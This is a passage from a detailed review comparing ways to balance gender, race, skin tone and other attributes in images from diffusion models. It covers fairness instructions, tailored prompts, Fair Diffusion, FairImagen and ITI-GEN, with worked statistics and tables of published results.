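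The model then generates the images as usual. Images that share a prompt need different seeds, since otherwise they would be identical. Nizam and Davis give every image its own seed and save the seed, the prompt and the intended group. When an attribute classifier labels the faces at the last step, the user can check each image against its intended group, as well as checking the totals.

### Fixed quotas and random draws

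Fixing the number of images for each demographic group in advance is a form of stratified sampling. A polling company might set a number of interviews for each region because a random sample from a single national list could include too few people from some regions. It still chooses people at random within each region. In a batch of tailored prompts, the demographic groups correspond to the regions, and the seeds provide the randomness within each group.

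Sakurai and Sato's description of image generation makes the same point in symbols. If y is the prompt, x the image and z the group shown, then

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

With a neutral prompt, the model determines how likely each group is, p(z | y), and what a member of that group looks like in the role, p(x | z, y). Tailored prompts replace p(z | y) with the user's target distribution, but the model still determines p(x | z, y).

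Researchers apply the target in two ways. Fu and colleagues divide the images evenly among the groups in advance, and Nizam and Davis also use fixed quotas. Sakurai and Sato instead draw a group at random for each image and append it to the prompt. The two approaches give nearly the same mix over thousands of images but differ considerably in a small batch.

Suppose the model always obeys the descriptor. With quotas of six and six, a batch of twelve always scores 1 on gender. If the user flips a fair coin for each image instead, the number of women k varies, and the score is 1 − |k − 6|/6. There are 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely sequences of coin flips, which divide up as follows:

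| Split | Sequences | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 6 | 924 | 22.6% | 1.00 | 0.226 |
| 7 to 5 | 1,584 | 38.7% | 0.83 | 0.322 |
| 8 to 4 | 990 | 24.2% | 0.67 | 0.161 |
| 9 to 3 | 440 | 10.7% | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| 10 to 2 | 132 | 3.2% | 0.33 | 0.011 |
| 11 to 1 | 24 | 0.6% | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| 12 to 0 | 2 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to about 0.77, the same average score as for a neutral prompt with even odds. The loss shrinks as batches grow, with the average rising to 0.92 for 100 images and 0.97 for 1,000.

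With more groups, random draws can also miss one altogether. Sakurai and Sato showed their human evaluators sets of nine images. If a user picks one of three genders at random for each image in a set of that size, at least one gender will be missing about 8 percent of the time, whereas quotas would give three images of each.

Random draws have some advantages over quotas. Quotas require the user to know the batch size, so they don't help a service whose customers each ask for one picture, unless the service keeps a running count. Random draws also give very small groups their proper share over many batches, while rounding quotas can exclude them permanently. A sensible compromise is to fix the whole-number part of each group's allocation and assign only the leftover images at random. With five racial groups and twelve images, each group gets two images and the other two are assigned by random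 draw. With any of these approaches, it is worth shuffling the results before displaying them, since a viewer who sees only the first six images of an unshuffled batch may see only women.

### When an image does not match its descriptor

Quotas control what the prompts ask for, and the images may still show something else. The compliance rate measures this. It is the share of images prompted with a given descriptor that the classifier then labels as that group. For a full picture, the researcher needs a table of how often each descriptor produces each group. If C_ij is the fraction of images with descriptor i that show group j, the observed share of group j is

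p_j = Σ_i q_i C_ij

Suppose the model obeys all six "male" prompts but only four of the six "female" ones:

| Descriptor | Images | Shows a man | Shows a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| female | 6 | 33% | 67% |

The share of women is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33, or four images in twelve, and the fairness score is 0.67.

With two groups and equal quotas, the score equals 1 minus the difference between the two compliance rates, so errors that cancel out do not lower it. If four of six "male" prompts and four of six "female" prompts worked, the batch would contain six men and six women and score a perfect 1, although a third of the images showed the wrong group. The table is therefore needed alongside the score to check whether images match their prompts.

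Quotas keep some of their advantage when the model doesn't always follow the descriptors. If it follows each one 90 percent of the time, a batch of twelve with fixed quotas averages 0.88 on gender, while a batch assigned by coin flips still averages 0.77.

*Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme failure. For each attribute tested, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 104 headshots from each of two opposite descriptions. The totals were exactly even for gender, but the divergence reported for eyeglasses corresponds to 189 images of one kind and 19 of the other. The researchers explain that asking for a person "without glasses" makes glasses more likely, so the 189 were presumably the people wearing them. Only 104 prompts asked for glasses, which means that at least 85 of the 104 prompts for no glasses failed.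 The researchers found the CLIP labels behind these counts unreliable, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The cause is the same weakness with negation that affects fairness instructions, and the remedy is a negative prompt. In the guidance formula, the software replaces the noise estimate made without the prompt with one made from the unwanted word:

ε = ε(z, n) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

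Here c is the embedding of the prompt and n is the embedding of "eyeglasses", so each step moves the image away from eyeglasses. This is seldom necessary for demographic groups because most can be named directly, and "a woman" is a better descriptor than "not a man".

If compliance is low, the user can generate the failed images again with new seeds. In the CEO example, a "female" prompt works two times in three, so getting six women would take nine attempts on average. The user could also change the quotas. Nine "female" prompts and three "male" ones would give six women and six men on average, though chance would still affect the split. Changing the quotas can't always make up for low compliance. If "female" worked only 40 percent of the time and "male" always worked, even twelve "female" prompts would average fewer than five women.

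Changing the quotas also requires a good estimate of the compliance rate, and a single batch cannot provide one. Four successes out of six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. The rate may also differ between roles and model versions, so a figure measured on CEOs may not hold for firefighters. The measured rate also includes the classifier's mistakes, since an image that correctly shows a woman counts as a failure if the classifier labels her male.

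### How Fair Diffusion differs

Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion also assigns a group to each image, but it intervenes while the model is removing noise and leaves the prompt unchanged. Later papers nevertheless sometimes cite it as a source of tailored prompting.

The user enters a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". The software looks for the occupation in a table, which a user has filled in beforehand with the attributes to adjust. It then flips a coin. On heads, it steers the image towards "female person" and away from "male person", and on tails it does the opposite. The steering is an extra term in the noise estimate at each step:

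ε = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)] + γ(z, e)

The first two terms are ordinary guidance by the prompt c. The last term, γ, comes from semantic guidance (SEGA), an image-editing technique, and depends on the two steering phrases e. A user who wants a 70 to 30 split changes the odds of the coin flip. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the software steered every image, regardless of what the neutral prompt would have produced.

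The method's main advantage is that it changes little else in the picture. Starting from the same seed, it can turn a male firefighter into a female one with much the same pose and background. But it requires access to the denoising process, which commercial services that accept only text do not provide. It also depends on words the model has learned. Friedrich and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 seemed to have learned little about the meaning of "non-binary", which they tried as a steering phrase.

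The method draws each group at random, so its results vary by chance, as they do with coin-flip prompts. Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images per occupation and counted an occupation as fair if women made up 46 to 54 percent. Even if every image showed the group drawn for it, about 18 percent of occupations would miss that range. The technique doesn't require random draws, though, and a user could instead fix the steering directions in advance to meet a quota.

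Fair Diffusion is easily confused with tailored prompts because both begin by drawing a group for each image. Fu and colleagues write that their FairPrompt baseline follows Friedrich and colleagues as well as Sakurai and Sato. The second attribution fits, since Sakurai and Sato add a descriptor to each prompt. Sakurai and Sato also describe their method, with equal probabilities, as equivalent to Fair Diffusion. But Friedrich and colleagues treat the tailored prompt as a competitor to Fair Diffusion. They try "A photo of the face of a female firefighter" and report that it changed the whole composition without clearly changing the person's gender, though a single example is weak evidence of how well tailored prompts work in general. Shrestha and colleagues test the two methods separately with the same groups and find widely different scores, so a result for Fair Diffusion should not be read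 as a result for tailored prompts.

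## Direct comparisons of instructions and tailored prompts

A fair comparison between a general instruction and tailored prompts needs the same model, roles and attribute classifier for both, and three experiments meet these conditions. Fu et al. and Shrestha et al. ran both kinds of prompt as baselines for their own methods, so they had no stake in which did better. The third experiment is by Nizam and Davis, who had an interest in tailored prompts doing better because their proposed method allocates them.

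### Gender and race in Stable Diffusion 3

Fu and colleagues extended a standard list of 46 stereotyped jobs to 120, using 20 to tune the methods and the other 100 to test them. For each test job, they generated twelve images with each method, or 1,200 images per method, and used DeepFace to count the faces in each group. The instruction for gender was "Please avoid gender bias". The tailored prompts divided each batch evenly among the groups.

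Their own method, also called FairImagen, changes the prompt's embedding but not its words. It uses example prompts that name groups, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", to learn which directions in the embedding separate the groups, and removes those directions from the neutral prompt's embedding. It then adds back a random amount of a group's direction, because otherwise the faces look oddly neutral.

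| Method | Gender | Equivalent gender split | Race | Gender, joint setting | Race, joint setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.167 | 92 to 8 | 0.193 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.292 | 85 to 15 | 0.266 | 0.287 | 0.304 |
| Tailored prompts | 0.732 | 63 to 37 | 0.444 | 0.690 | 0.478 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 72 to 28 | 0.389 | 0.537 | 0.320 |

The splits in the third column come from halving the gender score to get the rarer gender's share. The splits are averages over occupations, and the rarer gender may be women in one job and men in another.

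The instruction raised the rarer gender from about one image in twelve to a little under two. Tailored prompts raised it to more than four. Put another way, the instruction closed

(0.292 − 0.167) / (0.732 − 0.167) = 0.22

or 22 percent of the gap between neutral and tailored prompts. Chance variation between images cannot explain such a low score, since an instruction that gave every image even odds would have averaged about 0.77 on batches of twelve. For most occupations the odds must have stayed far from even, or else swung too far the other way. The score is the same in either case.

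On race, the instruction closed 29 percent of the gap between neutral and tailored prompts. The race scores can be expressed as the number of images in a batch of twelve that would have to change racial group for the groups to be equally represented. That number is 7.7 with neutral prompts, 7.0 with the instruction, 5.9 with FairImagen and 5.3 with tailored prompts. The worst possible number is 9.6, so even tailored prompts left the batches far from balanced.

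In the joint setting, each method was used to balance gender and race at once. Tailored prompts did slightly worse on gender and slightly better on race than when they addressed one attribute at a time. The general instruction closed 24 percent of the gap on gender and 39 percent on race. FairImagen kept most of its advantage on gender but barely outperformed the instruction on race.

Fu and colleagues also repeated the gender experiment with ten different seeds. The standard deviation of the score was 0.006 for neutral prompts, 0.010 for the instruction, 0.019 for tailored prompts and 0.024 for FairImagen. The gap of 0.44 between the instruction and tailored prompts is about twenty times what would be expected from the seeds alone. FairImagen's shortfall of 0.17 against tailored prompts is also too large to be due to chance.

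Neither kind of prompt did much harm to the pictures, at least by the two automatic measures. The CLIPScores here are multiplied by 2.5, as is common, and higher is better for both measures:

| Method | CLIPScore: gender / race / joint | MUSIQ: gender / race / joint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.785 / 0.785 / 0.785 | 0.574 / 0.574 / 0.574 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.755 / 0.761 / 0.764 | 0.601 / 0.574 / 0.591 |
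| Tailored prompts | 0.766 / 0.752 / 0.747 | 0.586 / 0.566 / 0.574 |
| FairImagen | 0.771 / 0.760 / 0.753 | 0.541 / 0.536 / 0.544 |

Both kinds of prompt slightly weakened the match between image and text. The instruction weakened it more for gender, while tailored prompts weakened it more for race and in the joint setting. With both kinds of prompt, the images looked about as good as before or better, whereas FairImagen made them look somewhat worse every time.

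A side experiment with FairImagen suggests why tailored prompts have such an advantage. Shifting every embedding by the same amount gave a gender score of 0.242, while drawing the size of the shift at random from the values found in the example prompts gave 0.455. A fixed shift has the same weakness as a general instruction because it pushes every image the same way. Shifts of a fixed size in a random direction (toward one gender or the other) scored only 0.258, however, so varying the push is not enough by itself.

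The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only one short instruction, phrased as something to avoid. Text encoders tend to handle such phrasing badly, so a better wording might have closed more of the gap.

### Age, gender and skin tone in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Shrestha and colleagues had used a longer instruction a year earlier, and it did rather better. It followed Bansal and colleagues' wording, "if all individuals can be", and ended with "irrespective of their age, gender and skin tone". Their tailored prompts covered the same three attributes.

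The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80 prompts such as "Photo of a doctor", with 20 images per prompt. The roles included artists, musicians, athletes, food workers, security staff and scientists. DeepFace estimated age, which the researchers sorted into six bands, and CLIP labelled gender. For skin tone, they matched the average colour of the facial skin to the nearest of ten reference tones. They counted any image without a face as a member of the most common group, which penalises methods that spoil faces.

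The diversity scores are normalised entropies averaged over the prompts, so higher is better. In the intersectional column, each combination of age, gender and skin tone counts as its own group. FairRAG, the researchers' own method, retrieves photographs of varied people from a database and uses one as an extra input for each image.

| Method | Age | Gender | Skin tone | Intersectional | CLIP similarity | FID (lower is better) |
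|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.220 | 0.273 | 0.224 | 0.188 | 0.142 | 85.3 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 0.132 | 93.9 |
| Tailored prompts | 0.426 | 0.766 | 0.334 | 0.341 | 0.144 | 74.1 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.225 | 0.371 | 0.223 | 0.196 | 0.142 | 87.8 |
| FairRAG | 0.559 | 0.800 | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.146 | 51.8 |

Tailored prompts did clearly better than the general instruction on gender. The instruction closed 36 percent of the gap between neutral and tailored prompts, a larger share than in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

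The instruction did slightly better than tailored prompts on age and skin tone. The difference on age is only 0.013, which could easily be chance with 20 images per prompt. Fu and colleagues also found almost no difference between the two kinds of prompt on age, so age descriptors may be weak. The difference on skin tone is slightly larger, at 0.028, but tailored prompts had only three skin-tone descriptors to cover a ten-tone scale, which limited their possible score.

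Tailored prompts and the instruction scored nearly the same over the combined groups, at 0.341 and 0.333 respectively. Shrestha and colleagues also break this score down by type of job. Tailored prompts led in five of the eight categories, and the instruction led for food workers, science and technology jobs, and the mixed category of other roles.

The instruction did worse on image quality. It often filled the picture with a grid of small sub-images. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that it produced several people when they wanted one. CLIP similarity fell and FID rose, so both worsened. Tailored prompts improved on the neutral prompt by both measures. Part of the FID improvement may come from the greater variety of people, which probably makes the images more similar to the real photographs that FID uses for comparison. Shrestha and colleagues still judged many of the settings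 in the images from tailored prompts synthetic and unrealistic.

The grids also make the instruction's diversity scores less reliable. Small faces are hard to classify, and scattered errors in labeling age or skin tone make the images appear more diverse than they are. This could explain some of the instruction's lead on those two attributes, though the researchers did not test it.

### Skin tone across thirty occupations

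Nizam and Davis found a much larger difference on skin tone. They used Realistic Vision and 30 occupations, ten each of high, moderate and low status, and generated 50 headshots per occupation with each method. Their program measured the colour of each face, and they grouped the results into light, medium and dark, with a target of one third each. The scores are squared alignment errors, so lower is better, and the worst possible score is 0.667.

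| Occupations | Neutral prompt | ENTIGEN instruction | Fair Diffusion | Allocated tailored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status | 0.179 | 0.305 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate status | 0.122 | 0.294 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low status | 0.087 | 0.535 | 0.170 | 0.039 |
| Average | 0.129 | 0.378 | 0.086 | 0.030 |

The instruction almost tripled the average error by making most people dark-skinned: 78 percent in high-status jobs, 77 percent in moderate-status jobs and 93 percent in low-status jobs. Neutral prompts already over-represented dark skin tones in low-status jobs, so the instruction reinforced the stereotype it was supposed to counter.

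Allocated prompts had the lowest average error. Fair Diffusion was the most accurate for moderate-status jobs, but for low-status jobs it was less accurate than no intervention. Allocated prompts also reduced the average error on other models, from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo and from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These tests did not include the instruction.

Some of the errors for neutral prompts are inconsistent with the skin-tone shares in the same paper. In high-status jobs, one light tone made up 69 percent of the images and dark tones under 2 percent, which implies an error of at least 0.227, but the table lists 0.179. In low-status jobs, shares of 24 percent light and 48 percent dark would give an error of about 0.03 if the researchers pooled the images, but the table lists 0.087. Averaging the error across occupations could explain the second mismatch but not the first,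 so the exact improvement over neutral prompts is uncertain. The figures for the instruction are consistent, since a dark share of 93 percent implies an error of about 0.53.

More seriously, Nizam and Davis do not specify, in the main text or the appendix, which ENTIGEN wording they used. Bansal and colleagues wrote separate instructions for gender and skin colour, and there is no obvious reason for a gender instruction to darken skin this much. Nizam and Davis describe the method as relying on "hard-coded entity variations", an odd description of a general ethical clause. They may have implemented something different from the original ENTIGEN.

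Another baseline, Zhang and colleagues' ITI-GEN, which uses example photographs, also failed here by producing mostly dark-skinned people, with an average error of 0.335. It balanced skin tone almost perfectly in its developers' own tests. Since two such different methods failed in the same direction, the researchers may have set them up incorrectly.

### Does "dark skin" move the model more than "light skin"?

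Nizam and Davis offer another explanation. Light skin is the default in many training pictures, so captions seldom mention it but more often mention dark skin. The model would then learn a strong association for "dark skin" and only a weak one for "light skin", so prompts naming both would pull the whole set of images toward dark tones.

This does not explain the ENTIGEN result if the researchers used one of the original instructions, because those mention at most "skin color" and never a particular tone.

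The explanation also fits poorly with the success of Nizam and Davis's own prompts. If "light skin" had little effect, tailored prompts would fail wherever the model's default is dark. Neutral images of "a person suspected of a crime" skewed toward darker tones, but when the researchers divided the prompts equally among six skin types, each type's share of the criminal-context images came within two percentage points of its target. Descriptors for lighter skin must have worked at least some of the time, although matching totals do not prove that each image matched its own prompt.

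Their occupation prompts are a weaker test because many named a race rather than a skin tone, but they do support the first half of the explanation. When the researchers asked for 80 percent Black people in high-status jobs, 43 of 50 images had the darkest skin type, so a descriptor can easily overcome a default toward light skin. The researchers did not report the reverse test, which would set a mostly white target for jobs where the default is dark skin.

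*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It tested six skin-tone descriptors, from "pale skin" to "dark skin". Lu generated 200 images per descriptor with each of three models, varying hairstyle, clothing, lighting and background, and had people label the results. SDXL produced the requested tone 61 percent of the time and a fast variant of Stable Diffusion 3 did so 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected from random guessing.

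SDXL often drew dark skin as brown and light skin as a darker tone, so its errors at both ends shifted toward the middle. Nizam and Davis describe a different pattern. The Stable Diffusion 3 variant mainly confused the middle tones. FLUX.1-dev, from another developer, fits Nizam and Davis's account better, because it followed "pale skin" in only 49 of 200 images. But its results also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Pale skin appeared in 33 of the 40 images whose prompts included snow or a night scene, compared with 16 of the other 160. Braided hair tended to make the skin darker, even when "pale" was the only skin tone in the prompt.

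Models respond unequally to skin-tone descriptors, but the pattern varies by model, and "dark" does not always have the stronger effect. Lu did not test Realistic Vision, so "dark" could still have the stronger effect in that model.

The phrase "skin color" is a more likely cause of the darkening. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, added Bansal and colleagues' skin-colour instruction to six prompts on SDXL, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. Three usually produced light-skinned people ("a wealthy person", "a lawyer", "a person wearing a suit") and three darker-skinned people ("a low-income person", "a felon", "a person wearing a basketball jersey"). The researchers generated twelve images for each version of a prompt and labelled the skin tones themselves.

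The instruction shifted images for the first three prompts toward darker skin, as intended, although SDXL and Midjourney then made every lawyer dark-skinned. For the other three prompts, it did not increase the number of light-skinned people and generally strengthened the existing skew. Fraser and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the instruction with just "skin color". They concluded that the models were responding to the keyword and not to the sentence around it.

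They also searched LAION-5B for "skin color" and found mostly pictures of darker-skinned people, so Nizam and Davis's argument about captions for "dark skin" also applies to this supposedly neutral phrase. A search for "gender" returned mostly covers of gender studies textbooks. That may be why instructions about gender have weaker and less consistent effects, since the word isn't associated with a particular kind of face.

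The study is a small pilot, but the direction of the change matches what Nizam and Davis saw, including the increase in dark skin where it was already over-represented. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift towards one group with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 200 images for each of five prompts, such as "a headshot of a doctor", and measured how far the mix of pale and other skin was from even, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which runs from 0 for an even split to 0.693 when everyone is in one group. The divergence was 0.308 with neutral prompts, 0.644 with an ethical instruction (equivalent to a split of about 99 to 1) and 0.003 with tailored prompts. It does not show which group was in the majority, though the other studies suggest that it was not the pale one.

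Gallo Fernández and colleagues repeated the tailored-prompt part of the experiment and also got a near-perfect score. Their divergence of 0.0004 corresponds to 107 images of one kind and 101 of the other. However, these counts depend on the same unreliable CLIP labels as their figures for eyeglasses.

Shrestha and colleagues' instruction increased the variety of skin tones, which seems to conflict with these findings. It included "skin tone" together with age and gender, so the keyword may have had less influence. Their score also doesn't measure whether skin tones became lighter or darker. Several of the ten tones are dark, so a set of images could become darker overall and still score higher.

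### Agreement on direction, but not on scale

Both studies that measured gender found that tailored prompts balanced it far better than general instructions did, although the studies used different models, instructions and classifiers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the gender divergences Zhang and colleagues report are equivalent to a split of 89 to 11 with neutral prompts, 76 to 24 with the instruction and almost exactly even with tailored prompts.

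For race and skin tone, tailored prompts have a less consistent advantage. They did better than the general instruction in two of the three main experiments and slightly worse in Shrestha and colleagues'. According to the published figures, tailored prompts improved on neutral prompts for every attribute in all three. The instruction did so in two but made the imbalance much worse in the third, a risk not seen with tailored prompts in these tests.

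The size of tailored prompts' advantage cannot be compared directly across these studies because they use different measures. On gender, tailored prompts had an entropy of 0.766 in Shrestha and colleagues' study and a fairness score of 0.732 in Fu and colleagues', but the higher number probably reflects the less even result. If every prompt had the same split, an entropy of 0.766 would mean 78 to 22, or a fairness score of 0.45. If about three quarters of the prompts were perfectly balanced and the rest showed one gender, the fairness score would be 0.77. The published average fits either case, so converting it exactly requires the results for each prompt.

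Nizam and Davis's error of 0.030 is on a third scale, where lower is better, and applies to three skin-tone groups. The studies also generate different numbers of images per prompt (12, 20 and 50), and small batches look less balanced through chance alone. Each study uses a different sentence as its instruction.

The methods' rankings are safer to compare across experiments than their scores, but the rankings vary too. Fair Diffusion did far better than the instruction in Nizam and Davis's experiment but far worse than it in Shrestha and colleagues' experiment. ITI-GEN was almost perfect on gender in its developers' tests, but in Fu and colleagues' experiment it scored 0.270 on gender, slightly below the one-sentence instruction.

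## Whether tailored prompts are an upper bound

Researchers include an upper-bound baseline in a comparison to show how much improvement is possible. They usually give it help that a practical method would not have, such as the correct answers or unlimited human effort, and then see how close the practical methods come. Fu and colleagues use FairPrompt, their version of tailored prompts, in this way. On gender, their own method, FairImagen, covered

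(0.560 − 0.167) / (0.732 − 0.167) = 0.70

or 70 percent of the distance from the neutral prompt's score to the supposed ceiling. If the real ceiling is 1, it covered only 47 percent. On race, FairImagen covered 78 percent of the distance to FairPrompt, but only 29 percent of the distance to the highest score that twelve images allow.

Fu and colleagues call FairPrompt an upper bound for two reasons. Each prompt is "specifically tailored for fairness", and writing one for every image takes so much time and labour that the method mainly serves to illustrate the best possible performance. The labour is a reason not to count FairPrompt as a competitor, but it doesn't affect how high a score can go. The label also seems inconsistent with an early table in the paper comparing types of remedy, which marks prompt-based methods as lacking strong bias mitigation.

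Labeling FairPrompt an upper bound affects how readers interpret the results. FairPrompt scored higher than FairImagen on the paper's combined measure of fairness, text match and image quality in all three main settings (0.695 versus 0.624 for gender). A reader who took FairPrompt for an ordinary competing method would conclude that adding a word or two to the prompt works better than FairImagen.

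"Upper bound" could mean that no higher score is possible, that the same image model could not score higher, or only that no other method in the comparison scored higher. The evidence for each claim is different.

### The highest possible score

When N images leave a remainder of r after division by k groups, the best possible fairness score is

1 − r(k − r) / ( N(k − 1) )

For twelve images and five racial groups, the most even split is 3, 3, 2, 2, 2. Two groups have a share of 0.25 and three have 0.167, so the absolute deviations from an equal share of 0.2 add up to 0.2. Dividing by 2(1 − 1/5) = 1.6 gives 0.125, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.875. For the ten combinations of race and gender, the deviations add up to 0.267, the divisor is 1.8, and the score is 0.852.

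| Groups scored | Most even split of 12 images | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 genders | 6, 6 | 1 |
| 3 age bands | 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| 5 racial groups | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.875 |
| 10 combinations of race and gender | 2, 2 and eight groups of 1 | 0.852 |

These ceilings assume one correctly labelled face per image. Fu and colleagues count every face, so a batch with fifteen faces could in principle score 1 on race. Generating ten or fifteen images per prompt instead of twelve would also have removed the shortfall.

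FairPrompt reached 73 percent of the maximum for gender and 51 percent for race, so it is not an upper bound in the mathematical sense.

The number of images per prompt matters even more when a study scores many combinations of attributes. Shrestha and colleagues score 120 combinations of age, gender and skin tone but generate only 20 images per prompt. At most 20 of the combinations can appear, so normalised entropy cannot exceed log 20 / log 120 = 0.63. Their tailored prompts scored 0.341, which is about a third of 1 but just over half of the highest score possible with 20 images.

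### The best that Stable Diffusion can do

Any model's best result depends on how many attempts it gets. Fu and colleagues' results imply that about one face in twelve generated from neutral prompts belonged to the rarer gender. If a CEO prompt produced women at that rate, a user would need about 72 images to get six women, and could then discard the surplus men to have a perfectly balanced batch. Asking whether tailored prompts are an upper bound therefore only makes sense for a fixed number of attempts, which here was one per image.

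On that budget, fixed quotas would give a score of 1 if the model followed every gender descriptor. FairPrompt's 0.732 is below the 0.77 that a model that followed every descriptor would average if coin flips chose the descriptors. Failures that affect both genders equally cannot explain this, because they partly cancel out and never bring the average below 0.77. With fixed quotas, the model must have failed more often for one gender than for the other. For example, if every "male" prompt and 73 percent of "female" prompts worked, the average would be almost exactly what Fu and colleagues report.

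That would be a surprisingly low success rate. In *FairQueue*, a study of prompts learned from photographs, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) also tested hand-written descriptors, generating 500 headshots for each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images showed the requested gender 99.8 percent of the time for "male" and 99.2 percent for "female". A batch of twelve at those rates would average 0.99. Prompts that name an occupation are a harder test, since "female" has to override the stereotype attached to a word like "firefighter", but Stable Diffusion 3 is also a much newer model.

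Some of the loss may be measurement error. DeepFace would have to label 27 percent of women as men to account for the whole shortfall. Gupta and Brown disagreed with it on only 2 of 50 images, although most of the faces in that sample were probably men. Missed faces would also lower the score. If DeepFace missed one face in a balanced batch of 12, the split would become 6 to 5 and the score would fall from 1 to 0.91.

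Alternatively, Fu and colleagues may have drawn a gender at random for each image. They write that they apply the prompts "evenly", which suggests fixed quotas, but random draws would leave only the small gap between 0.77 and 0.732 to explain. They report a standard deviation of 0.019 between seeds, which does not distinguish the two explanations because both predict about 0.018 across a hundred occupations.

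Whatever the cause, 0.732 is probably not the best that Stable Diffusion 3 can do on gender. When FairPrompt targeted gender and race together, its gender score varied between experiments, from 0.690 in the main one to 0.652 in a supplementary one.

### A possible explanation for the low race score

Fu and colleagues count five racial groups, but the paper does not list the descriptors that FairPrompt used. When they explain how FairImagen handles race and gender together, their example has only three racial groups: white, Asian and Black. If FairPrompt also named only those three, a perfectly obedient model would produce four images of each and none of the other two groups. The deviations would be 0.133 for each of the three groups and 0.2 for each of the missing two, adding up to 0.8, and the score would be

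1 − 0.8/1.6 = 0.5

More generally, if the prompts name only m of the k scored groups, each equally often, the score can be at most (m − 1)/(k − 1). With five scored racial groups, naming two would give at most 0.25 and naming four at most 0.75.

FairPrompt scored 0.444 when it targeted race alone, and 0.478 and 0.482 in the two experiments that combined race with gender. All three scores are just under 0.5, which would happen if the prompts covered only three groups and the model followed nearly every descriptor.

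This is a hypothesis, and some evidence contradicts it. Fu and colleagues write that in occupations where neutral prompts gave mostly white people, FairImagen and FairPrompt increased the representation of Latino Hispanic, Black and Asian people. DeepFace might have labeled faces as Latino Hispanic when the prompts described them as something else, which could also push a measured score above 0.5. But FairPrompt may have named all five groups. In that case, if every failed image came out as white, a little over half of the images for the other four groups must have failed.

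The list of prompts would show how many racial groups FairPrompt included, which affects whether it can be called an upper bound. If it included three, its race score mostly reflects an incomplete list of descriptors, and adding two more could raise the score considerably without any change to the model.

### Attributes that are hard to put into words

A descriptor can also fail because of its wording. Zhang and colleagues' ITI-GEN addresses this problem by learning from photographs. It adds three learned tokens to the neutral prompt for each category. A token is normally a word or part of a word, but these are lists of numbers that training adjusts.

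The training compares two categories at a time, such as pale skin and other skin. It takes the difference between the average CLIP embeddings of their reference photographs, ΔI, and the difference between the embeddings of their prompts, ΔP. It then adjusts the tokens to minimise

1 − (ΔI · ΔP) / ( |ΔI| |ΔP| )

which is 0 when the two differences point in the same direction. The user generates images from each learned prompt equally often, as with tailored prompts in words.

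Teo and colleagues tested ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 reference photographs per category. Their method, FairQueue, uses the neutral prompt for the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, then switches to ITI-GEN's prompt and multiplies the influence of the learned tokens by ten. They report fairness as the distance between the measured shares and an even split. The last three columns of the table convert this distance into the share of the larger group, so 50 percent is ideal.

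| Attribute and its opposite | How often the hand-written prompts worked | Larger group, hand-written | Larger group, ITI-GEN | Larger group, FairQueue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 99.8% / 99.2% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Young / old | 97.8% / 98.4% | 50.3% | 50.9% | 51.1% |
| Smiling / no smile | 98.2% / 97.8% | 50.2% | 58.8% | 54.9% |
| High / low cheekbones | 96.6% / 98.8% | 51.1% | 72.5% | 50.3% |
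| Pale skin / no pale skin | 91.3% / 7.8% | 91.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Eyeglasses / none | 97.4% / 2.4% | 97.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Moustache / none | 90.4% / 13.6% | 88.4% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Chubby / not chubby | 98.2% / 30.4% | 83.9% | 57.9% | 58.4% |

Hand-written prompts did about as well as ITI-GEN's learned prompts on gender and age, and better on smiles and cheekbones, but they failed badly on the last four attributes. The learned prompts came much closer to an even split there with the same image model, so these tailored prompts were far from the model's limit.

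CLIP's weakness with negation is a better explanation for the four failures than ambiguous language, the cause Teo and colleagues suggest. All four involve a prompt with "no" or "without" in it, and "without eyeglasses" is not ambiguous to a human reader. For some of these attributes, a user could avoid negation by writing "clean-shaven" or "slim". With Zhang and colleagues' own tailored prompts, the same version of Stable Diffusion produced images split almost evenly between pale and other skin. Differences in wording probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies' results, though the studies also measured skin tone differently.

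Newer text encoders may not solve the problem. When Teo and colleagues repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 3, the hand-written prompts gave splits of about 97 to 3 for eyeglasses and 91 to 9 for pale skin, nearly the same as with the older model.

### What learned prompts do to the images

FairQueue mainly argues that ITI-GEN's learned prompts degrade some of the images. Prompts for headshots sometimes produced dogs, several distorted faces or vague cartoons. The photographs of smiling and unsmiling people used to learn the prompts also differ in pose, hairstyle and accessories, and Teo and colleagues suspect that the tokens pick up those differences too. Using 2,000 photographs per category instead of 200 did not help.

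They compared image quality with that of hand-written prompts for two attributes:

| Attribute | Method | Match to the neutral prompt (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Hand-written prompts | 0.672 | 79.8 |
| Smiling | ITI-GEN | 0.605 | 88.6 |
| Smiling | FairQueue | 0.674 | 80.0 |
| High cheekbones | Hand-written prompts | 0.672 | 80.3 |
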